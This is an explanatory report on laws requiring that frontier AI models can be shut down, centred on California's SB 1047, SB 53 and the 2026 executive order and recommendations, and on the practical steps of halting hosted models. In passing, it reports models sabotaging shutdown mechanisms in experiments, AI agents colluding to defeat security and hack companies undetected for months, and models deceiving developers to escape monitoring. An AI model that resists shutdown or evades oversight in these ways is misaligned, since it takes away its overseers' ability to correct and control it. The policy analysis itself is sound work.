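# Laws requiring that frontier AI models can be shut down, and whether the power can be used once people depend on them

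## What a shutdown requirement covers

A shutdown requirement is a legal rule about halting an artificial intelligence system that people are already using. Recent proposals mostly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which lawmakers usually define by the computing power or money used to train them. Some of these rules would require a developer to keep a working means of halting its model, while others would let a public authority order a halt. Politicians and commentators call both a "kill switch", a phrase that appears in the title of a bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

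Few such rules are in force. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) reviewed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding duty or power to stop anything. Three of the seven, from the European Union, Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system while it is running, and the other four cover stopping a service or someone's use of it. The count somewhat understates how common these rules are, because thirteen of the forty documents are American state statutes on companion chatbots, which address a much narrower problem. Still, no American law written for AI gives any authority the power to halt a running system.

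How much a shutdown rule can achieve depends first on where the copies of a model sit and who runs them.

### How a model reaches its users

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised processors, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. To halt a trained model, a government may therefore have to find many small sites, rather than watch the few enormous ones where training happens.

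Most people have only hosted access to a model, meaning they send requests over the internet to computers that hold its weights and receive answers back. The developer can refuse further requests at any time.

Even a hosted model is many copies running at once. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, using three kinds of processor (McAllister, 2025, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*). The postmortem followed a series of faults that affected the copies separately. In the worst hour, a routing error affected 16% of requests to one Claude model (InfoQ, 2025). Because the copies can also stop separately, switching off one group of machines does not switch off the model.

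Cloud resale puts a second company between the developer and the customer, and products built on the model add more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that specialised applications are often built on general-purpose models, and a hospital or bank may buy such an application without ever dealing with the model's developer. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Monique Bhargava distinguishes the developer, the firm that builds a system around the model, and the company that uses the result, or downstream user. The downstream user does not always know when a supplier has turned on an AI feature, and cannot shut it off because the software runs on someone else's premises. Some companies now ask suppliers for contract terms that would let them stop the AI.

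All of this assumes that only the developer holds the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download a copy, run it privately or train it further to make a modified version, called a derivative. The developer cannot shut those copies down. For this reason, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) left open models out of *Deployment corrections*, an early plan for dealing with dangerous models after release. They also warned about a less visible case, in which a business partner holds the weights of a model that the public can reach only through hosted access. Whether the developer can shut down the partner's copy then depends on their contract and on who controls the machines.

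### Halting a hosted model, step by step

Shutdown rules are easiest to apply to hosted models, but shutting one down still takes several actions in different places. Perez identifies six points where someone can halt an AI system that acts on the world: the model, its connections to other tools, the server running the surrounding program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the electricity supply. Different firms usually control these points. None of the surveyed laws specifies the order of action. One plausible order, given below, starts with the part that the developer controls most directly.

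One way to shut down a model is to refuse new requests. The developer's servers stop accepting prompts, and chat windows and connected products return errors. Developers already do this to individual customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical controls on models in use, records that Anthropic can slow, suspend or end access for an organisation that breaks the company's usage policy. Refusing new requests does not stop other software from carrying out instructions the model has already issued.

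*Stop running agents.* An agent is a model joined to a program that can use tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. The model only produces text requesting an email, and the program, which holds the password, sends it. Cutting off the model therefore leaves the program running, perhaps with several actions under way. The program's operator, often the customer, has to revoke its passwords or close its connections. A program that loses one tool may retry or find another route, and its operator can restart it on a different server. Telling the model to stop is not enough. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Those tests were artificial and don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they are a good reason to put the control somewhere the agent cannot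 reach. Stopping the agent does not undo the messages it has sent, the orders it has placed or the records it has changed.

To shut down a model, operators have to disable every copy on every platform. They keep spare capacity so that when one machine fails, another takes over its traffic. If they miss a copy during a shutdown, requests will move to it in the same way. Cutting the power is the crudest method. It can corrupt the logs that investigators would need, and it has no effect on a copy running in another company's data centre.

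*Notify resellers and users.* Cloud companies and product builders have to close their own routes to the model, so a notice has no effect until they act on it. Voluntary cooperation has limits. When security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008, one participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything because they would quit. Notice also affects how much damage the shutdown does. O'Brien and colleagues would have the developer contact safety-critical customers first and move them to a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A planned retirement leaves time for this. OpenAI announces retirements in advance, although *Beyond Training* notes that customers are not rerouted automatically and must arrange the move themselves. In an emergency, customers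 may see an error message before they receive the notice.

A shutdown should preserve the model's weights, because investigators may need them to work out what went wrong and the developer needs them to restore service. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under a shutdown order to keep the weights and the operating records. O'Brien and colleagues list destroying the model as one possible form of shutdown, but deletion would be hard to prove. Barnett points out that ordinary training scatters copies across many processors and saves numerous intermediate versions, and that nobody yet has a way to verify that all of them are gone. While the weights are preserved, the owner can restart the model and a thief could run it.

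The order of these steps can matter as much as the steps themselves. Perez compares the process to shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, and where the law expects trained operators to bring the process down in sequence. Software that schedules hospital staff doesn't pose the same physical danger, but stopping it halfway through a job could leave only half the rota changed, and someone would need to know which shifts were affected.

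Many dangers don't require a full shutdown, so a graduated response starts with milder measures and keeps shutdown for the worst cases. O'Brien and colleagues sort the milder measures into limits on particular users, the number of requests, what the model can do, and what customers may use it for. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company discovers that strangers are using its model to run a campaign against a small country's government. It reduces the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except customers on a list drawn up beforehand, such as emergency services. This works only if the company knows who those customers are, which is harder when they get the model through another firm's product.

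### Four rules under one name

In law, "kill switch" can refer to any of four things, and a statute may contain one without the others.

A shutdown mandate, as this report uses the term, is an engineering requirement. The developer must build and maintain the means of halting its model, whether or not anyone ever uses them.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a shutdown requirement, and the AI Kill Switch Act would impose one nationwide.

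A developer may be able to shut a model down without having decided when it would do so. A law can therefore also require the developer to write down its conditions for a shutdown in advance. SB 1047 included this requirement. O'Brien and colleagues give an example of a usable condition. If there were firm evidence that somebody had used the model to design a new pathogen, the company would call an emergency meeting, keep access open only for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous model. Perez read the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found commitments to delay or withhold development or release, but no provision for halting a model already in service.

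A government's power to order a shutdown gives it the decision, or at least the final say, instead of the company. A government can issue such an order without a statute designed for the purpose. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline, for example, was an export-control measure. A government can also issue an order without a shutdown mandate requiring the company to be able to shut its models down, but then the official who signs it can only hope that the company is able to comply.

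Part of the duty to prepare for a shutdown would fall on organisations that use AI models but don't build them. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services going at a defined minimum during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. O'Brien and colleagues would write fallback plans into the contracts between developers and safety-critical customers. Legislators could easily leave this preparation out of a shutdown bill because it adds nothing to the power to halt a model, but it affects whether anyone will be willing to use that power.

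### Formal and usable leverage

Formal leverage is the legal right and the technical ability to halt a model. Usable leverage is the part of formal leverage that a decision-maker could exercise with consequences they would accept.

A household can turn off its boiler at any time. If the boiler starts making an alarming noise in July, somebody turns it off. In January, with a baby in the house and no other heating, the switch still works, but the family will probably put up with the noise until the engineer comes. If they had an electric heater, they would turn the boiler off.

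Stopping an AI system takes both legal authority and technical means, and either can be missing. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. A stop was possible but absent in 632 cases, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority. In cases involving physical harm or agents, it was more often the technical means. The legal share is partly due to Perez's decision to count deepfakes spread through online platforms as a gap in the law. The distinction is still useful because a shutdown mandate supplies the technical means, while a power to order a halt supplies the authority.

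Having both does not ensure that anyone will act. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach becomes unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. Pilots have their own reasons for continuing, so the figure does not carry over to AI, but it does show how often people fail to use a working stop even when they are required to. The AI examples from before 2023 are more encouraging but probably less informative. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observed that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it, and they expected companies to be more reluctant to withdraw models that had become part of other people's work.

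Six questions help to show how much of a formal power is usable, whether the power appears in a bill, a statute or an order that a government has already given:

- Who decides? It may be the developer, a cloud company, a minister or a court, and the person with the authority may not control the machines.
- On what trigger? Some rules wait for harm to occur and others act on a risk. Many leave the company to judge whether its own model has crossed the line.
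- What stops? The answer could be one account, one function, the hosted model, or every derivative that the developer controls.
- How fast? An hour may be too slow for an agent that is moving money and far too quick for a hospital that needs to find replacement staff.
- Who bears the cost? The developer loses revenue, but its customers, and the people they serve, may lose more.
- What takes over? An older model, a rival's model, ordinary software and manual work are all possible, provided that somebody has kept them ready.

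## California's SB 1047 and its full-shutdown clause

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of very large AI models to be able to turn the models off and to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Legislators amended it ten times between March and August. Wikipedia's article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, records final votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, and the veto on 29 September.

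The bill never took effect, but its history is useful because the drafters had to decide whose copies of a model a developer must be able to stop, and they changed their answer during the year.

### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost, using average cloud prices at the start of training. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

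From 2027 a state agency would have updated the operation counts each year, while the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. The bill would have covered few companies, if any, at first. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June, put the main threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence.

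A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every covered model and derivative that the developer controlled. Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the duty extended to every copy of a hosted model on the developer's own machines. The bill did not define "controlled", so a court might have had to decide whether the term covered a copy that a cloud company ran under a resale contract.

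The bill required the developer to have this capability before it began training the model, which fits the definition, since a mechanism built later couldn't halt a training run. The shutdown had to be prompt, though the bill gave no number of hours, and developers could choose the method. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance each year. The bill didn't require anyone to rehearse a shutdown, so an auditor might have approved a mechanism that had never stopped a model in heavy use.

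The bill also required each developer to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, but set none itself. The developer had to put these conditions in a written safety protocol, publish the protocol with redactions, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

A company's written shutdown conditions would have had some legal force, because the bill required the company to implement its protocol as written. If a developer had promised to shut its model down when somebody stole the weights, it would have broken the law by keeping the model in service after a theft. It would also have had to report the theft to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and the Attorney General could then have compared the incident with the unredacted protocol. A cautious company could have avoided this liability by choosing very narrow conditions. It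 could also have revised them later, provided it published any material change within 30 days.

### The sentence on critical infrastructure

One sentence in the bill dealt with the harm a shutdown might do. It required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The sentence appears in the 22 August print of *Senate Bill No. 1047* but not in the original bill or the committee's June draft.

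The company would at least have had to consider the effect on hospitals, water systems and banks before shutting the model down. But the bill did not require it to keep a list of such users, whether they got the model directly or through another firm, or to warn them.

The sentence also gave the developer no way to weigh one danger against another. Suppose a company suspects its model is helping someone plan an attack on a power grid, and several hospitals use the same model to schedule emergency staff. Shutting it down might prevent the attack, but it would disrupt the hospitals. The bill didn't specify how likely or serious a disruption had to be before it mattered, or when the company should go ahead anyway. It also didn't require anyone to keep a fallback ready. If the hospitals had no other way to schedule staff, the company would have learned this only during the shutdown, because the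 duty didn't apply until then.

The reference to "particular covered model derivatives" suggests that legislators expected some copies to need separate treatment. A developer might, for example, have left the hospitals' copies running for another day. But the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping every derivative under the developer's control, so sparing some of them would have been a partial shutdown. Although the bill did not forbid partial shutdowns, it did not require developers to build the means for them, so a developer could have complied with a single switch for everything.

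The words "as appropriate" would have made the duty difficult to enforce. In principle the Attorney General could have sued a company whose careless shutdown injured patients, but the company could have answered that it had considered the risk and judged the model more dangerous. A company reluctant to lose revenue could also have used the duty as an excuse to delay a shutdown, citing the risk to hospitals, though sometimes that risk would have justified the delay.

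### Who could have forced a shutdown

The final bill left the decision to shut down a model with the developer. The Attorney General could sue over a violation, and a court could issue an injunction. If the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. A company that had never built a shutdown mechanism, but whose model had caused no harm or imminent threat, risked an injunction but not this penalty.

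Earlier drafts were more explicit. The committee's June analysis listed a court order for a full shutdown, and even deletion of the model and its weights, among the remedies available after harm or when a threat was imminent. In a letter to Wiener that August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected that start-ups and other businesses relying on a model "may suddenly lose access" if the Attorney General ordered a shutdown. The letter overstated the Attorney General's power, because a court would have had to grant the order. It was right, however, that customers would have lost their service, through no fault of their own.

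The final text no longer mentions a court-ordered full shutdown or deletion. A judge could probably still have halted a model under the general power to grant injunctions. Legislators also dropped a plan for a state office to describe which kinds of AI incident might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response.

SB 1047 would also have exempted a product or service from the developer's duties where those duties strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract. If an agency's contract guaranteed uninterrupted service, the developer could have argued that the contract took priority over the shutdown duty. The mandate would therefore have been weakest for some of the users who might find a shutdown hardest to accept, including the armed forces.

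### The duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 would also have given a shutdown switch to the companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as a group of machines with very fast connections, usable for training AI and capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

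The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to identify the customer, ask about the purpose of the work, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources used to train or run models under the customer's control.

A cluster operator can shut down the machines a model runs on without understanding the model. This would have been valuable if a developer had refused to act or lost control of its own systems. The operator's duty was also broader than the developer's in one respect. Once a customer used enough computing power to trigger the duty, it covered every model the customer was training or running on the cluster, whatever its size. But most users of AI only run finished models, which normally takes too little computing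 power to trigger the duty.

The bill did not explain when an operator should use this switch. An earlier draft had required a shutdown capability "in the event of an emergency", but the Assembly committee removed those words. Unlike developers, operators did not have to publish conditions for a shutdown, and the sentence on critical infrastructure applied only to developers. An operator that ignored its duties would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. A large cloud company might have worried more about cutting off a major customer by mistake than about these fines.

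### How other people's copies dropped out

The first version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which Wiener introduced on 7 February, was much broader. It defined a full shutdown as halting a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer and storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", who could be any individual or private organisation. Read literally, the bill required a developer that had published a model's weights to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop.

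Under this version, a developer did not need the shutdown capability if it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in its model. The Assembly committee later removed this exemption, so every covered model would have needed a means of shutdown, even if its developer believed it was harmless.

In the 5 June print of *Senate Bill No. 1047*, legislators narrowed the definition of a full shutdown to cover machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. They also excluded models obtained under a licence available to everyone without negotiation. This seems to describe an ordinary open-source licence, but a programmer could easily have failed to recognise it. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusions were needlessly hard to interpret and did not go far enough.

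The Assembly committee rewrote the definition again for its hearing on 18 June. It removed the passages about storage devices and licences, and limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a company could now build the shutdown mechanism into the hardware that ran a model instead of into the model itself.

The committee also closed a loophole that favoured developers. Earlier drafts exempted derivatives from most of the bill's requirements, and even an exact copy counted as a derivative. A company could therefore have copied its own model onto different machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. Basing the duty on control meant that it applied to the company's own copies but not to those controlled by others.

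The committee's wording still had two faults. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the listed items, so ending a training run would have been enough even if the finished model stayed online. The condition that the developer control the item applied to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. By 22 August legislators had corrected both faults. A developer now had to be able to stop training, the finished model and its derivatives, but the model and derivatives counted only if the developer controlled them.

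### The dispute over open weights

The argument over the bill became bitter. Senator Wiener told Fortune (2024) that it resembled the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. He accused two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors of misrepresenting the bill in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). The shutdown clause was one of the main complaints of people who publish or use open-weight models.

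Some opponents thought the clause required the impossible. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted opponents as saying that once someone has downloaded a model, "by design developers no longer have control". They wanted to know how a shutdown switch could work before legislators required one. The objection is sound, but it applies to the February bill. By the time the article appeared on 19 August, the committee had already removed copies outside the developer's control from the definition of a full shutdown.

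Others were more worried about liability. In April CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, told legislators that developers might be held liable for later uses they could not control, and that this would discourage them from publishing their models. It wanted the person who intended the harm to be liable.

Wiener and the bill's supporters treated the shutdown problem as a matter of wording. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Wiener promised to change the clause and to make clear that open-source developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explained that the resulting clause does not require a developer that has released its weights to shut down copies other people use, because the developer does not control them. The Assembly committee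 offered similar reassurance and added that downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch.

This fully answered the complaint about the shutdown duty but did much less for the complaint about liability, because other parts of the bill still covered derivatives that the developer did not control. The bill required a developer to take reasonable care, before releasing a model, that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a disaster, and it barred release if the risk was unreasonable. A company offering hosted access could hope to correct a mistake by shutting the model down, but a company publishing its weights would have had to judge the risk correctly before release.

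That decision would have been difficult, since a small amount of further training can change how a model behaves. The committee used GPT-4 as an example. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained it on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's own guidance indicated that fine-tuning could start to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many. Yet the original developer stayed responsible for a modified model until someone else's fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. Its remedy was to let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027.

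This explains why many open-source advocates still opposed the bill after the shutdown clause changed. In August Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which build or distribute open software and models, supported the bill's goals but asked for further changes to protect the open-source community. House Science Committee Democrats warned the Assembly's speaker that the bill would still encourage developers to keep their most capable models closed. The *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto made a similar prediction about the final version.

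They were probably right about the incentive. Whether that incentive was a fault in the bill depends on how dangerous one expects these models to become. If a published model can help somebody kill thousands of people, there is good reason for caution before publication, because nobody can recall the model afterward. If the danger is remote, the same rule discourages useful work in order to prevent something that may never happen. The amendment could not settle that disagreement. It stopped the bill from requiring a switch that no one could build, but the copies it excluded were also the hardest to stop.

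### An example: the hospital supplier

Suppose a developer has spent $150 million training a covered model. A company that sells software to hospitals obtains the weights and spends $200,000 fine-tuning a copy to draft discharge letters. It runs the copy in its own cloud account, and forty hospitals use the product. Other customers use the original model in different ways. The developer then decides on a full shutdown.

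| Copy of the model | Does the developer's duty cover it? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own hosted service | Yes | The developer |
| A copy that a cloud company resells for the developer | Only if the developer controls it | The cloud company, and perhaps the developer |
| The supplier's fine-tuned copy in its own cloud account | No | The supplier or its cloud company |
| A fine-tuned copy that the developer hosts for another customer | Probably | The developer |
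| A downloaded copy on a hospital's own computers | No | The hospital |

The supplier's copy would keep running. The developer might have a contractual right to demand that the supplier stop, but the supplier or its cloud company would have to do it, and SB 1047 would not have required either of them to act. The supplier was not a "developer" under the bill and had no safety duties, because it had spent far less than $10 million on fine-tuning. The cloud company could suspend the account under its ordinary terms of service. It would have needed the special shutdown capability only if the supplier were using enough computing power to train a covered model, and drafting discharge letters takes far less.

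The Attorney General would have had little power to act either, because a lawsuit under the bill required a violation and the supplier would not have committed one. The state would have needed another law, perhaps one on medical products or consumer protection.

The outcome would be different if the supplier had fine-tuned the model in a much larger training run that passed both thresholds, 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. Its version would then have become a covered model in its own right. The supplier would have needed its own means of shutting the model down and written conditions for doing so, and it would have had to consider the effect on the forty hospitals before a shutdown.

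The fourth row of the table is uncertain because of an apparent drafting mistake. The June draft counted any fine-tuned copy below the computing threshold as a derivative, but the final text counted such a copy only if fine-tuning it cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the full-shutdown duty might therefore not have covered a copy fine-tuned for $200,000, even on the developer's own servers, unless it counted as a copy combined with other software. The drafters can't have wanted this. The supporters' guide describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version, and courts would have had to interpret the bill liberally in line with its purposes. A judge would probably have treated the copy as covered, but a company resisting a shutdown could have argued otherwise.

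The gap in the clause benefits the forty hospitals because they still get their discharge letters when hospitals that depend on the developer's hosted service lose theirs. But if the developer shut the model down because of a dangerous fault, the supplier's copy may have the same fault. No provision expressly required the developer to warn the supplier, although the general duty of reasonable care might have.

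### The veto

Newsom's veto message did not mention the shutdown clause. He objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialised ones could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them.

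Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do. The veto is therefore little evidence of whether the shutdown clause would have worked. The criticism about where models are used is indirectly relevant to the clause, because a model's size is a poor guide to how much harm its sudden absence would cause. For example, a small model that runs a hospital's emergency rota may be harder to withdraw than a large one that writes advertisements.

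After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to draw up a framework for regulating frontier models, and Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

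## California after the veto: disclosure, then proposed shutdown orders

In the year after the veto, California's legislators replaced SB 1047 with a disclosure law that had no shutdown rule when Newsom signed it. In autumn 2026, Newsom made a proposal that goes further than the bill he had vetoed. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and state officials could order a shutdown.

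| Stage | What the developer must do about shutdown | Can the state order one? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Build and keep the means of a full shutdown | Only by asking a court for an injunction |
| SB 53, committee amendment of July 2025 | Disclose whether it can shut down models it controls | No |
| SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Nothing specific | No |
| Recommendations of November 2026 | Demonstrate that it can shut its models down | Yes, in an emergency |

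### SB 53 and the question it stopped asking

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report set out principles for legislators and did not endorse any particular bill. The experts wanted developers to disclose more about their safety work and outsiders to assess it, but they avoided SB 1047's shutdown requirement, one of that bill's most divisive parts. Senator Wiener was rewriting SB 53 to follow their advice, which did not cover shutdown.

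SB 53 attracted much less opposition than SB 1047 and passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0. In its analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "light-touch" and said it set no safety standards of its own. Large developers would have to publish a protocol explaining whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, and then follow it.

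The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor any model it controlled for critical safety incidents, how it would respond to one, and whom it would notify and how quickly. These incidents included the theft of model weights, a loss of control that injured people or damaged property, and a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring. Shutting the model down is an obvious response to at least the last two, but a developer could have complied without mentioning shutdown in its protocol.

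The committee proposed an amendment to fill this gap. Developers would have to disclose whether they kept the ability to shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. The committee called this "a disclosure requirement only", unlike the mandate in SB 1047, so a company that answered "no" would still have complied.

Even so, the answer might have helped a hospital choosing between two suppliers, which could have asked why one had no means of stopping its model. The bill also prohibited materially false or misleading statements about how a developer managed catastrophic risk, so a company that answered "yes" without basis might have faced a penalty, though legislators had not yet set the amount. Another of the committee's amendments called for annual outside audits of whether developers followed their protocols, but only from 2030. Until then, the public would mostly have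 had to rely on the company's own account, from which the company could redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

Legislators dropped both the disclosure requirement and the audits before Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists published safety frameworks, risk assessments, transparency reports, incident reporting and civil penalties in its summary, but no duty concerning shutdown. Developers still have to explain how they would respond to a critical safety incident, and a company may choose to describe a shutdown procedure there, but the law does not require a company without one to say so.

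### The order of September 2026

Newsom reopened the question on 18 September 2026 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). His stated reasons were several apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons, and a series of cases in which AI agents defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies. Some of the agents had acted together, and some had gone undetected for months.

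The order told the state's Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on whether four changes to the law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers;
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that developers already file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation checking on an ongoing basis that it works;
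- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

This was a request for advice, with a deadline 59 days away, and it placed no duty on any developer. It concerned only a switch that companies would build, and none of the four items would have let the state decide when to use it.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the governor as reviving an idea he had vetoed two years earlier. The change is fairly consistent with his earlier position, since he had vetoed the bill for reasons other than that idea and could now point to real incidents as the evidence he had asked for.

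The incidents are weaker evidence that a switch would have helped. If nobody notices for months that an agent is breaking into other companies' systems, nobody will use the switch during those months. In such a case, better incident reporting, the fourth item on Newsom's list, matters at least as much as the third.

Five days later Newsom named four experts to advise the agency. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists them as Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter product leader and the first White House Chief Digital Officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on AI alignment and the design of regulation; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University, a former adviser to the US AI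 Safety Institute. Goldman counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field.

All four know government or the technology industry well, but none came from a hospital, a utility or a bank, where people would have to cope with a shutdown. The agency also consulted the California Office of Emergency Services, which plans for disasters and would be the natural source of knowledge about coping with one.

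### A state power to order a shutdown

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), under the recommendations companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The September order had asked about a shutdown mandate, and the agency recommended both a mandate and this emergency power.

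The state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Khari Johnson's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost. The developer would therefore get the first chance to act, which makes sense because its engineers know the model best and can often find a milder remedy than a shutdown.

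Refusal can be hard to identify. Suppose criminals are using a model to break into hospital networks, and the developer suspends every account it can connect to them but keeps the model running. State officials expect the criminals to open new accounts the next day and want the whole model offline, while the company may sincerely believe it has done enough. A bill would have to specify whether officials could still call this a refusal, and how long a company could investigate before they could treat its silence as one. The test would need to prevent companies from holding off an order indefinitely with small concessions, without letting officials overrule a reasonable response whenever they preferred a harsher one.

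A company might also agree to stop its model and then find that it can't. An order wouldn't help then, so the recommendations pair it with a duty to demonstrate a shutdown in advance.

Officials also need to learn of the danger in time to act. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. The agency would shorten this to 48 hours and require companies to report more kinds of incidents. That is much faster, but an agent can do a lot of damage in two days, so an official relying on these reports would often be deciding whether to prevent a second incident after the first had already done its harm.

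The governor's summary of the recommendations does not identify who would sign an order or explain what part a court would play. Under SB 1047 the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge first. An "immediate" shutdown leaves little time for that, so a legislature that wanted both speed and judicial control would probably let the order take effect and give the company a prompt hearing afterwards. American courts have long accepted this arrangement in emergencies. For example, a health inspector can seize spoiled food before a trial, as long as the owner can contest the seizure later.

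The comparison works less well for a model that many people use. The owner of the food suffers most of the loss and can go to court to recover it. When a model goes offline, much of the loss falls on customers who are not parties to the case, and a ruling in the developer's favour a week later would not undo the disruption to a clinic that had relied on the model. Those customers would be better protected if a judge or an official had to ask what will stop working before the order is issued. Automatic expiry after a few days would also help, since the state would have to justify each extension with fresh evidence.

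Neither the governor's summary nor Johnson's longer list of recommendations includes any measure for people who depend on a model. SB 1047 at least required developers, in vague terms, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. A similar duty would be more useful if it applied to the state, because a company knows its own customers but an emergency office can ask hospitals and water agencies directly how they would cope with a shutdown. Newsom's order mentions state pilot projects that use AI to improve public services, so halting a popular model might also halt part of the state's own work.

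Shutdown orders from California are also difficult because several of the largest developers are based there but serve people everywhere. An order that blocked access only for Californians would spare users elsewhere, but it would do little about an agent attacking Californian companies from a customer's account in another state. A complete halt would stop the agent, but it would also cut off hospitals and businesses elsewhere, in places where voters had no say in choosing the official who ordered it.

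### Demonstrating a shutdown

The July 2025 amendment would have required companies to declare whether they could shut a model down, while the November recommendations call for developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can. A company can make a declaration after talking to its engineers, but a demonstration requires it to carry out the procedure, which may fail.

Suppose a developer runs its model on three cloud services and believes it can stop every copy within ten minutes. In a test, the copies on two of the services stop on time. On the third, an automatic system treats the shutdown as a fault and starts replacement machines, which keep answering requests until someone finds them two hours later. The company's earlier declaration would have been sincere but wrong. Reading its protocol would not have revealed the error, because the protocol described what the engineers expected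 to happen.

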